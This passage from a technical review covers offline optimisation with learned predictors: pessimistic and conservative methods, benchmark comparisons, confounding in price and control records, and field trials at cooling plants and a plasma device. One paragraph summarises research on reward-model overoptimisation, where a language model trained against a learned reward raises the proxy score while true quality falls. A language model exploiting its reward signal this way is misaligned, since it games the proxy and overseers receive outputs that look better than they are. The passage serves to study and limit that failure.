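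Coverage doesn't always require records near x⋆. In *Designs from data*, Kumar and Geng (2021) give the example of an outcome that is the sum of separate effects. If the records include the best value of each setting, a model that adds up the effects can find the best combination even if no record contains it. In their two-variable illustration, the fitted model led to a better design than any on record. They point out that this would have been impossible if only one variable had changed across the data.

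Where coverage is poor, pessimism can miss a real improvement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a version that needs no formula for u. It keeps every predictor consistent with the data and scores each option by the lowest value any of them predicts. The five models of the stirred tank all fit its four records exactly. Their lowest prediction is 66.7 per cent at 4 minutes, 62.9 at 5 and 52.5 at 8. The pessimistic choice among these times is therefore 4 minutes, which has the highest recorded conversion, although the true conversion at 8 minutes is 80 per cent. A chemist who knew that the tank equation was correct could drop the other four models, choose 8 minutes and gain about 13 percentage points.

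### Training a predictor to score its own optima lower

Conservative objective models, or COMs, build the pessimism into the predictor, so they need no separate uncertainty estimate. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a neural network as follows:

1. Take 50 steps from recorded inputs in the direction that raises the current prediction fastest. The end points play the same role as ARCOO's high-risk inputs.
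2. Adjust the network to fit the recorded outcomes, while lowering its predictions at the end points and raising them at the recorded inputs.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, because the end points move as the network changes.

The quantity that training minimises is

The model f̂ is trained to minimise ½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the records + α × (average f̂ at the end points − average f̂ at the records).

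Raising the predictions at the records prevents the network from lowering every prediction. A very small α leaves the overestimates in place, and a very large one keeps the search from leaving the data. Trabucco and colleagues therefore let training adjust α to keep the difference between the two averages below a chosen limit. The final search starts from the best record and also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

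A simplified calculation shows what the extra term does. Let p be the density of the records and μ the density of the end points. If the end points stayed fixed and the network could choose its prediction at each input freely, the minimum would be at

f̂(x) = f(x) + α(1 − μ(x)/p(x)).

With α = 0.5, the adjustment would lower the prediction by 2 for an input five times as common among the end points as among the records. It would raise the prediction by 0.5 for an input the search never reaches. The adjustment depends on where the search goes, not on whether the prediction is wrong, so it also lowers high predictions that are correct.

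Trabucco and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that COMs do not overestimate unfamiliar inputs close to the data, but the proof doesn't cover distant ones. Tuning α is also difficult. Kumar and Geng call it one of the most important open problems, because accuracy on ordinary held-out records does not show how well a setting will work on new designs. Some researchers hold out only the best designs instead, which seems to work reasonably well, but nobody has shown that it is the best check.

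### Learning a policy from logged decisions

In many processes each decision changes the conditions for the next one. Offline reinforcement learning uses a log of such decisions and their results to learn a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state of the process. It estimates the value of an action as

reward now + value of the state that follows.

An overestimate for a rarely visited state therefore raises the estimated value of every action that leads to it. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from this sum at every step, working backwards from the last decision. By the earlier argument, the loss is then at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. For 24 hourly decisions with a penalty of 0.5 each, the limit is 24.

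Pessimism helps most when there are many possible sequences of actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* measures coverage by the ratio of how often a policy visits a state and takes a given action there to how often that pair appears in the log. The error bound grows with the square root of the largest such ratio. If two actions are available at each of 20 steps and every sequence leads to a different state, some policy has a ratio of at least 2²⁰, about a million, whatever the log contains. The bound for a method without pessimism has to account for that policy, while the bound for a pessimistic method depends only on the policy it is compared with. If the comparison policy's ratio is 10, the pessimistic bound is over 300 times smaller.

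Pessimism does not solve every problem in predicting the results of sequences of decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* cites a 1996 result that a standard method of estimating values by repeated regression can diverge even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the right answer. A richer class can make the problem worse.

Practical methods either lower the estimated values or keep the policy close to the logged decisions. COMs use a training rule adapted from a method that lowers the estimated values.

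Developers often train a language model by fitting a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then adjusting the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a larger reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its scores. Optimising against a smaller model kept raising that model's score, while the larger model's score rose and then fell. The usual remedy for this problem is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In the paper's tests, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It is weak against answers that the starting model rarely gives and the reward model hugely overrates. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to one in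 a hundred adds only 0.08 to the divergence, but if the reward model overstates that answer's reward by 1,000 points, the average predicted reward rises by 10. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a penalty based on the chi-square divergence, which would rise by about 100 for the same change, and found that this kind of penalty limited the problem better in practice.

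### Separating noise from ignorance in a factory

Factory data are noisy, and a penalty on total uncertainty would steer the search away from familiar settings whose outcomes merely vary a lot. A penalty on ensemble disagreement alone avoids this, but has the weakness that Kurniawan and colleagues found in their carbon models. Feng (2022), in *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, found the same weakness in data from a Siemens project on worm gears for car steering. As Feng replaced more of the inputs with random values, the disagreement rose until three inputs were random and then declined, while the spread of outcomes that the models predicted kept growing.

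Feng's method therefore uses both quantities. Each model in the ensemble is a generative network that produces imitation outcomes for given inputs, so it can represent noise of any shape. The penalised reward is

- (1 − κ) × the predicted reward, if the predicted spread is below a threshold and the reward is positive;
- (1 + κ) × the predicted reward, if the spread is below the threshold and the reward is zero or negative;
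- a fixed, very low value, if the spread is above the threshold.

Here κ is the average disagreement between pairs of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted reward of 0.90 with a κ of 0.3 falls to 0.63, so it ranks below a predicted reward of 0.85 with a κ of 0.05, which falls to 0.81. Because the penalty is a percentage of the reward, adding a constant to every reward could change the recommendation.

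The worm-gear data consisted of 19,760 records with three context variables, four machine settings and seven quality measurements. Operators had tuned the settings from experience. Feng reports that the learned policy increased the share of gears that passed inspection by 9 per cent when used on the production line. Technical and safety constraints ruled out testing the alternatives there, so it isn't known how much of the increase, if any, came from the penalty. Two estimates of the penalty's effect from the historical records differ. One puts the expected pass rate at 0.86 with the penalty and 0.85 without it, and the other puts it at 0.94 and 0.80.

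Feng made a direct comparison in a simulator of industrial control, creating one log with random actions and another with cautious actions that covered only a narrow range. All the rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Reward, random log | Reward, cautious log |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that produced the log | −247.0 | −216.3 |
| Generative ensemble, no penalty | −254.2 | −436.3 |
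| Generative ensemble, low reward for high disagreement | −258.4 | −344.4 |
| Generative ensemble, penalty on predicted spread | −239.0 | −222.8 |
| Gaussian networks, Feng's penalty | −270.1 | −319.8 |
| Generative ensemble, Feng's penalty | −207.3 | −201.1 |

Without the penalty, the policy scored about 47 points lower with the random log and 235 lower with the cautious one, as one would expect if the penalty matters most where the data are narrow. But with ordinary Gaussian networks, the same penalty produced a worse policy than the logged one in both cases. The penalty helped only with models that represented the noise well.

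### Results on Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (2022) is the standard set of test problems for offline optimisation. Each method receives a fixed set of records and returns 128 designs, and its score is usually the score of its best design. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (September 2026) compares 25 methods on five of the tasks. The designs are shapes of walking robots in Ant and D'Kitty, compositions of a material in Superconductor, and short DNA sequences that should bind to a protein in the two TF-Bind tasks.

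| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best record | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient ascent on one predictor | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the ensemble's lowest prediction | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
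| LTR | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

The value of pessimism depends on the task, which the average ranks don't show. On Ant, plain gradient ascent ended far below the best record, and conservative training more than tripled plain ascent's score. Using the lowest prediction in an ensemble hardly helped there, probably because the members made similar mistakes. On the last three tasks, plain ascent already beat the best record easily, and COMs did slightly worse than plain ascent.

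Of the two leading methods in the table, LTR trains its predictor to rank designs, while UGTL, the paper's own method, links recorded designs into paths from poor to good ones. An ensemble's average slope guides each step, and this guidance is weaker where the ensemble disagrees more. A generative model then learns from these paths and proposes new designs. UGTL uses uncertainty but doesn't subtract it from the predictions. The paper presents its theorem about accuracy along the search path as motivation for UGTL, not as a guarantee.

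Pessimism can do harm when the records are few and poor. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on three of these tasks and three RNA design tasks, using only the worst 1 per cent of the records. COMs had an average rank of 6.1, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.2. The paper's own method, OptBias, came first at 1.3. It is trained on artificial functions that resemble the records, and then on the real data. In a similar test in *ExPT* (2023), the best TF-Bind-8 design from COMs scored 0.124 in every run, the same as the best available record, so searching beyond the data had apparently gained nothing.

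Judging a method by the best of its 128 designs suits a laboratory that can test them all, but not a plant manager who will run only one. In the same *ExPT* test, the best Ant design from COMs scored 0.84, but its designs averaged 0.03. The ranking also doesn't measure the prediction gap.

### Can the benchmark's scores be trusted?

How the benchmark scores a proposed design depends on the task. For the TF-Bind tasks, it looks up the score, because laboratory measurements exist for every possible sequence. For Ant and D'Kitty, it runs a robot simulation. For Superconductor and several other tasks, it uses another fitted model, which can also be wrong about unfamiliar designs. That model's training data includes more records than the competing methods receive, including records of better designs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

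*ExPT* left out Superconductor because the task's scoring model was too inaccurate. If the September 2026 comparison also left it out, UGTL would still come first, with an average rank of 3.6, but the gap between COMs and plain gradient ascent would widen. Their average ranks are 10.3 and 12.0 with Superconductor included, and would be 8.6 and 14.3 without it. The case for conservative training is therefore stronger on the tasks with more reliable scores.

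Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested how much such scoring models affect the results on two other biological design tasks. They retrained the scoring model for a fluorescent protein five times, changing only the random seed, and three different methods ranked first across the five versions. Changing the model's architecture had a larger effect. One method ranked last of twelve under two architectures and second under the third.

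On the other task, which concerns 50-letter DNA sequences, one method came first with all five seeds. But fewer than 30 per cent of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility, compared with 65 per cent for COMs and over 90 per cent for several methods that model the distribution of the data. The top-ranked method may have done so well because of errors in the scoring model, which gave scores of 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences of a single repeated letter, although the best measured sequence scored only 0.73. Surana and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of plausible designs alongside the scores.

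## When a familiar input still gets a wrong prediction

Density estimates, hulls and ensembles all check a recommendation against the records, so they cannot reveal a fault in the records. A predictor can be badly wrong even at a setting that people have used hundreds of times if something unrecorded influenced both the past settings and the outcomes, if a controller adjusted the settings in response to the outcomes, or if the process has changed since.

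### A shop with two seasons

Suppose a shop's weekly sales are 100 − 5p in the quiet season, where p is the price, and 60 higher in the busy season. The shop has always charged 8 in the quiet season, when it sold 60 units a week, and 12 in the busy season, when it sold 100. An analyst who fits a straight line to prices and sales alone gets

predicted sales = 10p − 20,

so each extra unit of price seems to add 10 sales. If the optimiser stays within the range of past prices, it recommends 12 all year and predicts a weekly revenue of 1,200. In the quiet season the shop sells only 40 units at that price, and its revenue is 480.

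The price of 12 passes every check described so far. It lies inside the range and the hull, and its density is high because the shop charged it in every busy week. It also lies inside Zhu and Burer's extended hull, because the data include a price of 12 with sales of 100. The line fits held-out weeks exactly, so a conformal interval would shrink to a single point. An ensemble of such lines would make identical predictions, so a penalty on disagreement would be zero.

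The prediction gap is 720, but the best quiet-season price, 10, earns 500, so the shortfall is only 20. Most of the harm comes from buying stock to match the forecast. If the goods are perishable and the shop buys 100 units at 6 each, it loses 120 in a week when the old price would have made a profit of 120.

### Conditional support

A setting has conditional support if the records include it, or settings close to it, in the same context. The density p(x | c) describes how often people chose setting x in context c. If the two seasons are equally long, half of all records have a price of 12, but none of the quiet-season records do.

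A density check on settings and context together uses

p(x, c) = p(x | c) × p(c).

A check on joint density rejects a price of 12 in the quiet season, but only if someone recorded the season. It can also reject a routine setting because the context is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a cooling plant's records come from heatwaves, when operators always ran the fans at full speed. The combination of full speed and a heatwave has a low joint density, even though full speed is the only fan speed with any data in a heatwave. Since nobody can choose the weather, the check should use p(x | c), the density of the setting given the context, along with a count of the heatwave records to make sure there are enough to fit a model.

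Recording the season exposes the gap in the shop's data but does not fill it. Many models that include season fit all the records exactly, including these three:

| Effect of one unit of price on sales | Extra sales in the busy season | Predicted quiet-season sales at a price of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| −5 (true) | 60 | 40 |

Only records with different prices in the same season could show which model is right.

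### Confounding in price records

Statisticians call this problem confounding, which means that something that affects the outcome also influenced the choice of setting. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) defines the confounding error at a price as the average demand in the records with that price, minus the average demand if the seller had charged it every time. The shop's records at a price of 12 average 100 sales, but the shop would average 70 if it charged 12 all year. The error is therefore 30, and more records of the same kind would not reduce it.

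The error does not show up in the residuals, the differences between recorded and fitted sales, either. If the regression fits well, they average zero at every price, whether or not the price caused the sales. Bertsimas and Kallus proved that price and demand records alone cannot determine the best price, even when a linear model with well-behaved residuals fits them perfectly.

In their example, two analysts advise a campus shop that buys hoodies for 19 dollars and sells them for either 20 or 28. The shop sold an average of 1.11 a day at 20 dollars and 0.11 at 28. One analyst assumes that the shop set prices without regard to demand. This gives a daily profit of 1.11 dollars at 20 and 1.00 at 28, so 20 is better. The other assumes that the shop usually cut the price on days with a home game, when more people wanted a hoodie. This gives profits of 1.07 and 1.36, so 28 is better. Both models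 reproduce the records exactly, so choosing between them requires information about how the shop set its prices.

A wrong prediction on a familiar input can eliminate all the profit. Bertsimas and Kallus simulated a market where a regression of the right form, fitted to unlimited data, recommends a price of 4.33 and predicts a profit of about 64. The true profit at that price is zero, while a price of 2.5 would have earned 31.25. The recommended price is less than one standard deviation from the average past price, so a test of resemblance to past data would accept it.

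Small confounding errors do less harm. If demand falls linearly with price, and the confounding error is never more than a share γ of the highest average demand at any price, the recommended price earns at least

1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible profit. This is 96 per cent for a γ of 0.01 and 75 per cent for 0.05, but above about 0.17 the formula guarantees nothing. The analyst usually can't estimate γ from the records. A different bound avoids γ but assumes that prices tended to be low when demand was high, as when a shop combines discounts with advertising, and that both vary normally. If average demand is 30 per cent of its highest level, the recommended price then earns at least 91 per cent of the best profit.

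### Adjusting for recorded reasons

If the records include the reasons for past choices, the analyst can estimate the outcome separately for each context and then average over all contexts. Suppose the shop had also charged 12 in one quiet week in ten and 8 in one busy week in ten. These exceptions make it possible to compare the two prices within each season. The raw averages are 66 sales at 8 and 94 at 12, so higher prices still seem to increase sales. Averaging the two seasons equally gives (60 + 120)/2 = 90 at 8 and (40 + 100)/2 = 70 at 12. The difference is −20 sales over 4 units of price, which matches the true effect of −5 per unit.

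Bertsimas and Kallus tested the adjustment on the records of an online car-loan company, where the interest rate acts as the price. They divided applicants into 16 groups and compared the rate each method recommended with the best rate according to an adjusted estimate. The recommended rates were significantly worse than the best in 13 groups for an unadjusted flexible regression, 9 for an unadjusted logistic regression and 2 for an adjusted logistic regression. They estimate that the adjusted regression recovered 70 per cent of the profit lost by the flexible regression and 36 per cent of that lost by the unadjusted logistic one.

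These figures come from the same records, since nobody offered the new rates to customers. They also depend on the assumption that the recorded details, such as credit score, loan amount and type of car, include every reason for the quoted rate. The data's description mentions "credit information and other criteria", so some reasons may be missing. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) warns that prices often remain correlated with unobserved influences on demand even after such an adjustment.

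Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, used simulated markets to measure how much error can remain after adjusting for promotions, competitors' prices and season. For a product whose price changes coincided with promotions, a 1 per cent price rise cut sales by 1.19 per cent, but the median estimate was 0.10 per cent. An optimiser using that estimate would raise the price as far as its limits allowed. When the price moved together with a competitor's, the estimate had the wrong sign. Adjusting for more variables does not always help, because adjusting for a consequence of the price also distorts the estimate.

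### Records made under feedback control

Automatic controllers produce confounded records by design. Suppose each extra unit of steam raises a reactor's temperature by 2 degrees, and the controller adds 4 units for every degree below target. A cold feed that would have cooled the reactor by 9 degrees leaves it 1 degree below target, with 4 extra units of steam. A warm feed that would have heated it by 9 degrees leaves it 1 degree above target, with 4 fewer units. If nobody records the feed temperature, each extra unit of steam seems to lower the reactor's temperature by 0.25 degrees. An optimiser set to raise the temperature would therefore reduce the steam, and the new steam flow could be well within the usual range.

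The figure of −0.25 is minus one divided by the controller's 4 units per degree, so it describes the controller, not the reactor. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general result that the fitted model approaches the negative inverse of the controller when disturbances are large compared with deliberate changes. *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control* (2026) notes that a bias from noise correlated with the model's inputs does not disappear with longer records.

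Changes to the target can separate the two effects, if operators make them for reasons unrelated to the feed. When they raise the target by 9 degrees, the controller adds 4 units of steam and the temperature rises by 8 degrees. Dividing 8 by 4 gives the correct effect of 2 degrees per unit. The target is an instrumental variable here, something that changes the setting but affects the outcome only through it. An ordinary regression gets closer to the correct effect as the target changes grow. It gives 0.9 degrees per unit if the target varies as much as the disturbances, and 1.8 if it varies three times as much.

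For non-linear plants, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) shows that fitting the model to such an outside signal reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. In simulations in *Closed-Loop Consistent, Causal Data-Driven Predictive Control via SSARX* (2025), a standard data-driven controller remained clearly biased, while methods designed for feedback data became less biased as the amount of data grew.

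Engineers often cannot switch the controller off to collect cleaner data. A humanoid robot, for example, would fall over (Lippi, 2026, *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*). Lippi also describes an "identifiability trap": the better a controller holds a system steady, the less one can learn from the system's records about how it responds. A very steady plant has many records near its usual settings, but they contain little information about the effect of changing those settings.

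### A plant or market that has changed

Using a model can make it out of date. Lippi shows that a neural network trained on records from one controller changes the system's behaviour once the network helps control it. In a simulation of a single robot joint, the joint strayed from the intended movement when the network was fixed, and letting the network keep learning in small steps reduced the error.

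Processes also change for outside reasons, as when a catalyst ages or a competitor opens nearby. Suppose a competitor reduces the shop's quiet-season demand to 80 − 5p. At a price of 8, the shop then sells 40 units instead of 60, although the price and the season are the same. If nobody records the competitor's arrival, checking the inputs can't reveal the change, but comparing predicted sales with actual sales can.

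Detection takes time when outcomes are noisy. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 10 and the shop investigates any error above 30, a drop of 20 in average sales triggers an investigation in about 16 per cent of weeks, so the first would come after about six weeks on average.

*Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) describes a method that automates the response. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of new data from a reference set and sets an alarm limit that 99.73 per cent of the reference data fall below. With one reading a minute, about four readings a day would exceed the limit even if nothing had changed, so the method declares a new operating condition only after several have done so. It then trains an additional model and gives most weight to the models whose training data resemble current conditions. A Gaussian process corrects the remaining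 errors as they occur. In a simulated energy system, this was more accurate than standard ways of updating a model. The method assumes that sensors measure every outside influence on the process, which would not be true of the shop with the unrecorded competitor.

Monitoring also tests a model only at the settings in use. The shop's misleading line correctly predicts 60 sales at a price of 8, so it would pass every week until the shop raised the price.

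After an alarm, the old records may no longer apply. Cadahia Delgado proposes waiting until enough data have accumulated under the new conditions. The tests ran with that rule switched off, so they don't show whether waiting helps.

### What the constraint-learning studies assume

The avocado, food-basket and chemotherapy studies all restrict the optimiser to familiar inputs, but they differ in how far they can rule out these other errors.

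Zhu and Burer predict avocado sales from price, region, year and a marker for the peak season. They use sales in place of demand and set aside changes in demand over time, although they optimise prices for 2023 with records that end in 2022. Their boosted trees cannot continue a trend, so they treat 2023 like 2022. The predictor also treats past prices as if sellers had set them independently of demand. A poor harvest and a rise in demand can both push prices up, and the regression does not separate their effects.

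Zhu and Burer's hulls also don't ensure conditional support, because they pool all weeks of the year. The optimised week is off-peak, but a set of prices that occurred only in peak weeks could still fall inside the hulls. Zhu and Burer had no true demand curve to compare with, and they present the study as a source of insight rather than a measurement of error.

In the food-basket study, the formula for palatability depended only on the basket's contents, so confounding was impossible. The hull's large reduction in error is therefore good evidence about extrapolation, but not about the other problems. Maragno and colleagues suggest that surveys could supply the data in practice. People who received the plainer baskets might also have been hungrier, and their answers would make those baskets seem more palatable than they are.

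A wrong prediction would matter most in the chemotherapy study. Its 495 records, from 1979 to 2012, each describe a group of patients who received the same treatment in a clinical trial. Maragno and colleagues trained their models on trials up to 2008 and recommended treatments for later groups. They assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. But doctors may have tested the most intensive treatments on fitter patients, and the nine recorded context variables might not fully capture fitness. Random assignment within a trial would not remove such differences between trials.

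Because the hull leaves out the patients' characteristics, a treatment used only in fitter groups could pass for a frailer one.

Maragno and colleagues scored the recommended treatments without giving them to new patients. They used a second set of models, fitted to all the records, including the later trials. By this measure, average survival rose from 10.9 to 12.1 months, and the share of groups within the overall toxicity limit rose from 85 to 94 per cent. If the records are confounded, the second set of models has the same bias as the first, just as another line fitted to the shop's records would predict 100 sales at a price of 12. The comparison may also favour the recommendations because the optimiser selects treatments that model errors make look better than they are. Maragno and colleagues leave relaxing the assumption about confounding to future work.

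### Random variation and the decision to act

Random variation in the settings prevents confounding, because the choice of settings no longer depends on anything else that affects the outcome. *From Confounding to Learning* (2025) mentions a pricing method called "price-dithering", which adds small deliberate changes to the price.

The cost can be modest. If the shop chose randomly between 7 and 9 in quiet weeks, its average revenue would be 475 instead of 480. With a standard deviation of 10 in weekly sales, it would need about 100 weeks to estimate the effect of price to within a standard error of 1, at a total cost of 500. Choosing between 6 and 10 would cost 20 a week but take only 25 weeks, for the same total cost. Larger changes give an estimate sooner, though in a chemical plant they may be unsafe. Either experiment measures the effect only within the tested range and season. A controlled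 trial of the recommended setting would test that setting more directly, but would cover only that setting.

According to Cadahia Delgado, random price changes help when past prices varied too little or reacted to demand, but not when a competitor copies the test prices or another department runs a sales drive that lowers prices and raises sales at the same time. Those cases first require a change to the model or the organisation.

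A wrong estimate can still be worth acting on. If profit is a parabola in price, Cadahia Delgado shows that a price change improves on the current price only if the true best price is more than halfway from the current price to the recommended one. The shop's best price is 10, exactly halfway from 8 to 12, so moving from 8 to 12 leaves revenue at 480. Moving to 11 would raise it to 495, and moving to 13 would lower it to 455. A real seller needs price experiments to learn how often its recommendations meet this condition.

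Using records from the supermarket chain Dominick's, Cadahia Delgado compared estimates from one period with the effects of later price changes. Accurate estimates would give a slope of 1 between the two, but the slope was 0.22. The later changes were not randomised either, so the comparison is only approximate.

Refusing to act can also reduce earnings. In two simulated markets, Cadahia Delgado's system withheld a recommendation for 52 and 87 per cent of the products whose price effect the data could have identified, and it earned less than always following the optimiser. But it reduced the chance of a harmful price change from 9.9 to 0.2 per cent in one market and from 35.7 to 3.6 per cent in the other. Acting on the same share of products, chosen at random, would have reduced it to 1.6 and 5.0 per cent, so much of the reduction came from changing fewer prices.

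## Evidence from cooling systems, kilns, lasers and plasma devices

Most of the evidence so far comes from test functions, benchmarks and simulations, where researchers can look up the true outcome. Engineers have also used learned predictors to choose settings for two cooling plants, a plasma machine, a distillation column, a cement kiln and a laser. They tried the recommendations on the real cooling plants, plasma machine and distillation column. The laser heated a simulated steel plate, and nobody has yet run the settings recommended for the kiln.

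A successful trial shows that the whole system worked. Measuring what one check contributed requires also running the system without that check, which the engineers rarely did.

### Live trials at two cooling plants

A chiller plant cools the water for a building's air conditioning and sheds the heat through cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran at two chiller plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The core of the system resembles an algorithm that Google had used to cool its own data centres, where demand is steadier.

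The system controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest values of 24 readings that had to stay within limits. Every five minutes, the system made a choice as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules, with more of them close to the current settings than far away.
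2. Discard any combination whose predicted readings come within one standard deviation of breaking a limit, where the standard deviation measures the ensemble's disagreement.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted power use plus one standard deviation.

The system reversed the last penalty in 5 per cent of decisions, about 14 a day, favouring uncertain combinations to collect more informative data. It retrained the networks every day. Engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers to run, because the effects of that choice last for hours. The building's existing controller took over again if the new system broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable combination.

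Each trial lasted three months. The new system and the existing controller, which follows fixed rules, ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. They report detailed readings for one trial, in which the new system kept within most limits about as often as the existing controller.

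Because the two controllers alternated, weather and demand are unlikely to explain the savings. The comparison was also fair, since engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trials. However, the figures may not apply to a full year, because both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the system saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high.

The trials don't show how much the penalty on disagreement contributed. Luo and colleagues never ran the system without it, because conditions changed so much that each comparison would have needed its own long trial. The theory gives little reason to credit the penalty alone, because one standard deviation is probably too small to bound the errors of 100,000 candidates at once.

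The system also limited the harm from bad choices by making a new decision every five minutes and including the results in the next day's training. A manager who applies one recommendation for a month has neither safeguard.

### Records in which the settings hardly vary

The cooling plants had less than a year of data from the existing controller, whose fixed rules had kept many settings at the same value throughout. The early predictors fitted these records well, but their predictions barely changed when the settings did, because weather and load were enough to predict power use. The project had to solve this problem before the search could work.

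Luo and colleagues found this out by testing the predicted effect of each setting. In the records, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, and less than one at about 2,800. To test a model, the team took a real record, changed the number of chillers and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. They built a few dozen such relations from engineering knowledge and data, and used the combined score on these tests as their main criterion for putting a new model into service.

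To improve the score, the team cut the number of sensor readings in the model from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the predicted effects of the settings became more accurate. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected power use. The team then dropped the old controller's records and trained only on the new system's data, which was about a tenth the size but covered a wider range of settings.

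Requiring new settings to closely resemble the old records would have prevented some of the savings. The old controller kept the target temperature of the water from the cooling towers constant. The new system chose lower temperatures on average, which increased the towers' energy use but saved more energy in the chillers. Because the records contained only one target temperature, a density estimate would have ruled out any other. Only trials on the plant could show that the change was worthwhile.

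Plasma researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomised most of their settings from the start. Their Large Plasma Device produces a column of plasma up to 18 metres long. In *Machine-learned trends in mirror configurations in the Large Plasma Device*, Travis, Bortnik and Carter (2025) predicted the current that a probe collects at any point in the column. This current depends on the plasma's density and temperature. It usually varies along the column, but some experiments need it to be as even as possible.

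Travis and colleagues had 67 runs from two campaigns held 14 months apart. For 44 of them, they chose the magnetic field in three regions, the discharge voltage and the gas valve voltage by Latin hypercube sampling, which draws random combinations while covering each setting's range evenly. Random settings protect those runs from the confounding that misled the analyst of the shop's prices. The length of the gas puff was not randomised and was 38 milliseconds in all but seven runs.

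Travis and colleagues used the ensemble of five neural networks, each with its own estimate of noise, to evaluate all 56,700 combinations of the six settings in a grid. This took about two and a half minutes on one graphics card. They kept each setting within its recorded range but did nothing else to keep the search near the data. They used the ensemble's uncertainty to judge the results, not to penalise candidates.

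### The right order but the wrong values

The search for the most even column first led to a plasma too thin for many experiments. Travis and colleagues therefore required an average current of at least 7.5 milliamperes per square millimetre. They then ran the machine with the settings predicted to give the most even column, the least even column and one in between.

The model correctly predicted the order of the measured columns but not their values. The most even column had an average current of about 2, barely a quarter of the required minimum. The recommendation would have been useful to an experimenter who needed an even column, but not to one who needed a dense plasma.

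Putting the three columns in the correct order is also a fairly easy test, because chance alone would do it one time in six and two of the columns came from opposite ends of the ranking. Travis and colleagues lacked the machine time to try neighbouring settings, so nobody knows whether the recommended column was the most even available.

The values may have been wrong partly because the training data included few runs similar to the recommended settings. These settings combined the lowest midplane field, the highest discharge voltage and the shortest gas puff (5 milliseconds) in the search range. Only three training runs had such a short puff, and they differed only in their magnetic fields, so they provide little information about how a short puff interacts with the other settings. The recommendation passed the range test, but a density test might have flagged it. Travis and colleagues also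 mention uncalibrated probes and the unknown condition of the cathode, which supplies the discharge. They can't separate these possible causes using their measurements.

The ensemble's uncertainty did give some warning, as it was very large at the recommended settings compared with the typical error on held-out runs. It was also much larger than usual in a separate run at 160 volts, 10 volts above the training range, where the predictions were less accurate. But the machine was behaving oddly during that run, so the higher voltage may not have caused the whole error. On held-out runs, the uncertainty was too small by a factor of two to five, so it was useful for comparing the reliability of predictions but not as an error bar.

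Travis and colleagues also tried to correct the ensemble's overconfidence with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Strong weight decay brought the predicted uncertainty closer to the actual errors on held-out runs. But in the example they show, the uncertainty then stayed nearly constant as the probe position moved beyond the training data, whereas it rose without weight decay. They used the ensemble without weight decay, despite its worse calibration on held-out runs, because it gave a better warning when inputs were unfamiliar. An analyst who selects an uncertainty method only by its calibration on held-out records could make the opposite choice.

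### One campaign's records and the next campaign's plasma

In the plasma study, Travis and colleagues' models failed most clearly when trained on one campaign and tested on the other. In both directions, the error was close to or above that of a model that always predicts the same value.

| Model | Mean squared error (scaled data) |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every input | 0.036 |
| Trained on one campaign, tested on the other | Near or above 0.036 |
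| Ensemble trained on both campaigns | 0.0029 |
| The same, with an input that identifies the campaign | 0.0019 |

The machine had changed between the campaigns. Only one of its turbopumps was running during the first, so the neutral gas pressure was much higher. The probes had different calibrations, and the cathode was probably in a different condition. The probes were also at different positions along the column, so part of the failure may be ordinary extrapolation in position.

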